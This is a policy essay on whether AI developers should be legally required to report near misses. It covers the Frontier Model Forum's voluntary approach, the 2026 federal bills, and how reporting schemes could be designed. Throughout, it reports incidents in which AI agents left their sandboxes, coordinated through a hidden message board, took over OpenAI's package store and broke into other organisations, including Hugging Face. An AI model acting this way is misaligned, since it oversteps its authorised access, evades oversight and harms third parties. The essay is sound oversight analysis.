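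Mandatory schemes depend more on clear definitions. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited vague federal rules on safety defects by denying that a defect existed or that it affected safety. They also cite research on state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. AI developers could exploit vagueness in the same way as long as California's law leaves them to judge what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

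The nuclear programme also needed an agreed model of how an accident unfolds, and AI developers do not have one. Nobody could have reliably estimated the probability that the takeover of OpenAI's package store would lead to an attack on another company. The steps in an AI accident are also not independent, because hundreds of copies of one model may share the same weakness and, unlike broken generators, agents that communicate can help each other past the next barrier.

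However, AI developers have one advantage over aviation and nuclear power. A developer that has kept the transcript and the model can approximately recreate the moment before a near miss in a simulated environment, run events forward many times, and count how often the agent goes on to cause serious harm. Nobody can do this with a real airliner or reactor. Anthropic's replays of its break-ins were an early version of this. Such replays have limits, but they could give a regulator a measured figure where the NRC has to multiply estimates.

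Developers already meet the most basic condition because they have records to study. Their agents leave far more detailed records than a pilot's recollection of turbulence. Developers mostly lack an outside body with the right to see those records, the staff to understand them and the authority to require repairs.

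## Should near misses be reportable by law? The argument and the proposals

A law could create such a body and require AI developers to tell it about events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Many of the most informative events happen inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see them.
2. Other people could prevent harm if they knew about these events.
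3. Companies share too little of this information voluntarily.
4. A legal duty would make them share more.
5. The benefits of the duty would exceed its costs.

The evidence supports most of these premises, but its limits affect how a law should work. Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends mainly on how likely a serious accident is.

### How well the premises hold up

Informative events almost certainly happen without outsiders noticing. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found the message board in its package store, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed. Harmless events are also much more common than harmful ones. One healthcare estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events.

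But developers don't hold all the evidence. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents across ten of its own evaluation runs. A reporting duty limited to developers would miss events that a government tester or a contractor such as Irregular discovered first.

The best evidence that others can use information about incidents comes from July 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests and began the search that uncovered its own break-ins. But that attack was spectacular, and a short notice about agents leaving messages in a package store might not have had the same effect. JFrog heard about one of the precursors on 6 July but had no power over OpenAI's evaluations. A near-miss report is therefore useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it and contains enough detail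 to show what to do.

Voluntary reporting can work very well in some fields. US rules do not require pilots or airlines to report collisions with birds and other wildlife, yet a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of strikes involving commercial aircraft. However, AI developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet about incidents, whereas an airline can report a bird strike without embarrassment or revealing secrets.

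Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told Senate leaders in a September letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They acknowledged some progress from voluntary agreements but said these go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding safety standards and independent audits, which go well beyond a duty to report.

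A legal duty to report would probably produce more reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database of problems with medical products, because the law requires them to. That figure doesn't show how many they would have filed voluntarily, or how useful the reports are. A duty to report also can't reveal an event that the company has not found. A Claude model broke into another organisation's systems in April, but Anthropic could not have reported this before it searched its transcripts in July. A reporting law therefore needs to make developers search their records too.

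Nobody has worked out whether the benefits would exceed the costs, and Wei and Heim say explicitly that they did not try. A rough calculation helps to show what the answer depends on. Counting only money, a scheme pays for itself if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which it reduces the yearly probability of a serious accident, L is the loss from that accident, and C is the yearly cost of the scheme. Suppose the agency and all the developers together spend $50 million a year on it (an invented figure), and the accident would cost $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. The scheme would have to reduce the yearly probability by five percentage points. Someone who thinks the probability is only 2% to begin with should reject the scheme on this basis, because it can't remove more risk than there is. If the accident would cost $20 billion,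 a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

This calculation leaves out deaths, the smaller incidents the scheme might prevent, and any commercial secrets that leak. Even so, people who disagree about mandatory reporting often disagree about the probability of disaster, and better reporting would help settle that disagreement.

### The Frontier Model Forum's case for voluntary sharing

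The industry set out its own position on near misses in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026), which distinguishes between sharing and reporting. Developers, researchers and governments share information with one another continuously to prevent future harm. A company reports an event to an authority after it has crossed a defined threshold, usually because a law requires the report.

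The Forum accepts that near misses and precursors can matter for safety, but says voluntary channels are "generally better suited to surfacing and analyzing them". Its main reason is trust, since companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, and less still if telling a colleague at another company can trigger a duty to tell the government. It also warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts.

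This position has support outside the industry. Near-miss schemes in other fields tend to be voluntary, as Wei and Heim note, and NASA's aviation scheme, the best known, is one example. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* describes a proposal for a US database under which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and events involving weapons of mass destruction, but could choose whether to report near misses.

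One test of the Forum's position is its own scheme, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples. On the day the Forum published its position, one of OpenAI's agents left the note asking other agents for a protein file. OpenAI's staff noticed three warnings over the next eight weeks, and the company's account of that period mentions a report to JFrog but none to other developers.

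Messages sent through a confidential channel aren't public, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI told the other members something. But Anthropic, which belongs to the same scheme, began searching its logs only after OpenAI's public statement. It would presumably have started earlier if it had received a useful warning.

The scheme's limited scope and membership may explain part of this failure. The dangerous capabilities it covers include autonomy, so an agent that escapes its sandbox might fit, but a scoring rule that rewards shortcuts doesn't clearly fit anywhere. The Forum chose a narrow scope so that the information would be useful to the teams working on those problems. Hugging Face and JFrog, which had the most immediate use for a warning in May, are not members.

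Aviation has had both compulsory and voluntary reporting for decades, though the Forum also treats the two as competitors. A law could tie the duty to report to the event itself, so that discussing the event with another developer would create no extra obligation. Some members of Congress evidently think the two kinds of reporting can coexist. In July, Senator Adam Schiff and others introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) says is modelled on the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Its cosponsors include Nathaniel Moran, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, all of whom also sponsored bills that would make some incident reports compulsory.

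The Forum is right about deadlines and definitions, and a good law would follow its advice on both. Its argument that near-miss reporting should remain voluntary is much less convincing, because the voluntary channel already existed during the most important series of near misses so far and apparently made no difference.

### What a duty could make worse

Employees who expect a regulator or a court to read their notes may write fewer of them. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies deliberately keep less documentation if they fear someone will use it in a lawsuit. An AI developer could also delete transcripts after a few days, or discuss awkward alerts only by phone. A law meant to reveal near misses could then leave investigators with less evidence than they have now.

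A duty to keep logs would solve part of this problem. Software writes the transcripts automatically, so they survive unless the company deletes them, which a law can forbid. But a law can't make an on-call engineer write down a doubt. The engineer needs to believe that the note won't lead to punishment, and demands like Alabama's for the names of employees who raised concerns already make that harder to believe.

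Regulators may also receive far more reports than they can read. If every transcript that Anthropic's wider search flagged for review had required a report, officials would have received more than two million reports for each serious incident and learned almost nothing from them, even with full compliance by the companies.

Counting events by their cause would reduce the number of reports. OpenAI's agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main board, but the whole board needed only one report. Developers could report minor events as quarterly totals and describe only new or worsening ones individually. A narrow list of reportable events can also keep the numbers manageable, as it does in the US nuclear power industry, which filed 165 event reports in 2024. AI developers would probably file many more at first, while everyone learned which events were routine.

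A central store of reports would be very attractive to intruders. An honest report from OpenAI on 30 June 2026 would have described a working route out of its sandbox. A hostile government or an AI agent looking for a way around its restrictions could use such a report.

Developers already keep this information on their own systems, and intruders have entered those systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. With a central store, a single theft could expose every developer's information. An agency can reduce the danger by collecting less. The first notice could describe what the agent did without explaining how, and the transcripts could stay with the developer, where investigators could read them. Some risk would remain, which is a good reason not to create the store until the agency can protect it.

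Reports can also help people who want to sue the developer. A developer's lawyer who knows that a report may appear in court will remove the sentences about what staff should have noticed, which are the ones other developers need.

A law can bar the use of a near-miss report in court while still allowing legal action over the conduct it describes. This suits near misses because they have hurt nobody, so no victim loses evidence. Wei and Heim found a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment.

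The difficult case is a near miss that turns out to be a precursor. If OpenAI had reported the port sweep, Hugging Face could have used the report as evidence that OpenAI knew two weeks before the attack that its agents were out of bounds. Under a safe harbour, Hugging Face could not use the report, but it could still demand the original alerts and logs. That seems a fair compromise, provided a company loses the protection if it lies or ignores a danger it has reported.

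Vague reporting triggers are the most serious problem, because they reward companies for not looking for incidents. Suppose one developer searches every transcript and finds four incidents, while another searches none and finds nothing. If reports lead to penalties or bad publicity, the careless company does better. Vague wording makes this worse, since a cautious lawyer will report borderline events that a bold one won't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a discouraging precedent, a law Congress passed in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

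A law can avoid much of the vagueness by listing observable behaviour instead of asking companies to judge catastrophic risk. Staff can usually tell, for example, whether an agent reached a network it had no permission to use. The law would also have to require every developer to search its records and report how many it searched and how, so that developers gain no advantage by not looking. Officials should not publish rankings of developers based on the results, for the same reason that it was a mistake to rank self-driving cars by disengagements.

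### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a reporting duty for frontier AI, but members have proposed several. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June. The bill would require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. According to PYMNTS, the reportable incidents include a model's attempt to evade human oversight.

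The bill would cover at least some near misses, because an attempt is enough. But it may lack force, since Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* found no detailed penalties or enforcement mechanism. Moran introduced the bill two days before the port sweep at OpenAI. If it had been law, and if OpenAI had classed the agents' behaviour as an attempt to evade oversight, the company would have had to report by 4 July.

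In June, a draft of a broader federal law, the Great American AI Act, also defined critical safety incidents without requiring harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definitions in state laws, unlike the draft's, require death, injury or property loss. But the draft did not cover models that deceive their developers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, restored deception to the list of reportable incidents. It used California's four kinds of critical safety incident but no longer required death or injury for two of them, so a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model. Deception would still be reportable only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

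This wording would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store. It may not have covered the port sweep, because the bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control". Scoring errors in training would not be covered unless they led to one of the listed events.

The July bill gave developers 72 hours, starting when they learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so a company could not delay the deadline by postponing its own conclusion. Each day of a continuing violation could bring a separate penalty of up to $1 million. The bill would also have overridden state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September.

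Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, so its definitions may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals: Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The comparison does not cover incident reporting, so it doesn't show whether any of them would make near misses reportable.

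Other powers in these bills could still reveal some near misses. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or publicly. An evaluator might hear about a strange alert even if nobody filed a report. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but that requirement alone would reveal little about a prototype the developer never planned to release.

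The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that the government licenses. Under the July text they would have had access to the largest developers' unredacted records and staff, and would have reported at least every six months. Reporting on that schedule would be far too slow for a warning like the port sweep, but it could reveal a pattern across many small events.

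None of these bills is close to becoming law. Hashim and colleagues point out that only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Choosing the details

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal text on reporting, but its main purpose is to inform a regulator about serious events. A scheme for learning from near misses would differ in several ways.

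| Choice | FRONTIER Act, July text | A scheme for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Listed behaviour, such as leaving a sandbox or disabling a monitor, even if no harm follows |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short notice within 72 hours and a fuller account within a week of discovery |
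| Recipient | A Commerce Department official who also writes and enforces rules | A body that cannot punish developers |
| Confidentiality | Access for staff who need to know, and for state attorneys general who ask to receive reports | No access for prosecutors, and no company names in anything passed on |
| Safe harbour | None in the reporting section | Nobody may use the report as evidence, though they may use the original logs |
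| Logs | No duty in the reporting section to keep or search transcripts | A duty to keep transcripts for a fixed period and search them regularly |
| Lessons | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2028 | Technical alerts to developers within weeks |

A list of behaviours will become outdated as agents learn to do new things. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents, then notify a government agency promptly when one occurs. Developers know their own systems best, so this could keep the definitions current, but a company could also write definitions that exclude its most embarrassing events. A safer law would set a minimum list and let developers add to it.

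Choosing who receives the reports involves a trade-off. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a single official would make the rules, receive incident reports and license the private assessors. That official could act on a report at once, whereas a body with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, would have to persuade someone else to act. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make their own supervision look poor. Two recipients would be better than one. The regulator would receive reports of actual harm and immediate danger, and a separate body would receive the rest and be required to alert the regulator if lives were at risk.

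The number of recipients could easily grow from two to twenty. Wei and Heim found that 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which duplicate each other. A single form that software sends to the right office would avoid this duplication. The US Coast Guard runs a similar single contact point for reports of chemical spills and railway accidents.

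Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a standard set of components for AI incident reports in *AI Incidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A report would record the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had earlier proposed that the government collect mandatory, voluntary and citizens' reports within one framework.

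These components would need some changes for near misses. The severity of the harm is always zero, so the form should have fields for what harm was possible, what prevented it, and whether anyone at the company had seen similar behaviour before. The last field might have connected OpenAI's warnings.

CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that are not apparent when a company files its report. Independent investigation matters because a company's first account can be wrong, as OpenAI's was about why its agents attacked Hugging Face. It matters even more for near misses, because there is no victim to question the company's version.

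### The alert of 27 June under two laws

The port sweep at OpenAI shows how much these choices could matter. Suppose first that the law requires a report only if an event causes death, serious injury or very large property damage. On 27 June OpenAI's responders trace the alert to agents in a hacking test and discover the message board, and the on-call staff let the test continue. Nobody has been harmed, so OpenAI does not have to report anything. It still does not have to on 5 July, when staff find that the agents have taken over the package store. The agency first hears about the agents from the news on 21 July, and it may never receive a report, because the attack injured nobody.

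Now suppose the law has two tiers. Developers must report serious harm to a regulator, and must send a confidential notice to a separate body within 72 hours if agents communicate without permission or reach parts of a network that are off limits. OpenAI's responders know by 27 June that the agents have done both. The company must still send the notice even if it explains that this was a hacking test, because the duty depends on what the agents did, not on how worried its staff are.

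| Who | Under the harm-only law | Under the tiered law |
|---|---|---|
| Responders and on-call staff | Learn of the message board on 27 June | Learn of it on 27 June |
| Leaders of OpenAI's incident response | Still don't know of the board in early July | Know by 30 June, if one of them must sign the notice |
| Government body | Hears of the attack on 21 July, from the news | Has the notice by 30 June |
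| Other developers | Learn of the attack on 21 July, from the news | May receive an anonymous alert around the second week of July |
| Hugging Face | Learns on 20 July whose agents attacked it | Probably still learns on 20 July |

The government body would have had little time to help. If it had worked at the speed of NASA's aviation scheme, which gives analysts five working days to read a report, its deadline would have been 8 July because of the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The notice also would not have mentioned Hugging Face, because staff found nothing on 27 June that pointed to it.

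The effect inside OpenAI would have been more valuable. To write the fuller account, due on 4 July, someone would have had to examine the package store, where the agents had held administrator rights since 26 June. (With a deadline of two weeks instead of one, the account would have been due on 11 July, the day the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.) Even if no one had noticed the takeover until 5 July, the leaders handling it would have known that the agents were working together through a message board. They would have had a much better reason to keep the evaluations closed, though they could still have decided to reopen them.

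The tiered law could also have failed. Staff might have described the board so blandly that nobody senior paid attention, or the body might have received fifty similar notices that week. OpenAI has not published how many such alerts it had, so it is impossible to say how much this one would have stood out.

The chances would have been better if the law had applied in May. The team that saw agents using the board around 26 May would have had to send a notice by about 29 May. The 30 June notice would then have been the second about the same board, and an analyst who compared the two could have asked OpenAI why its agents were still using it.
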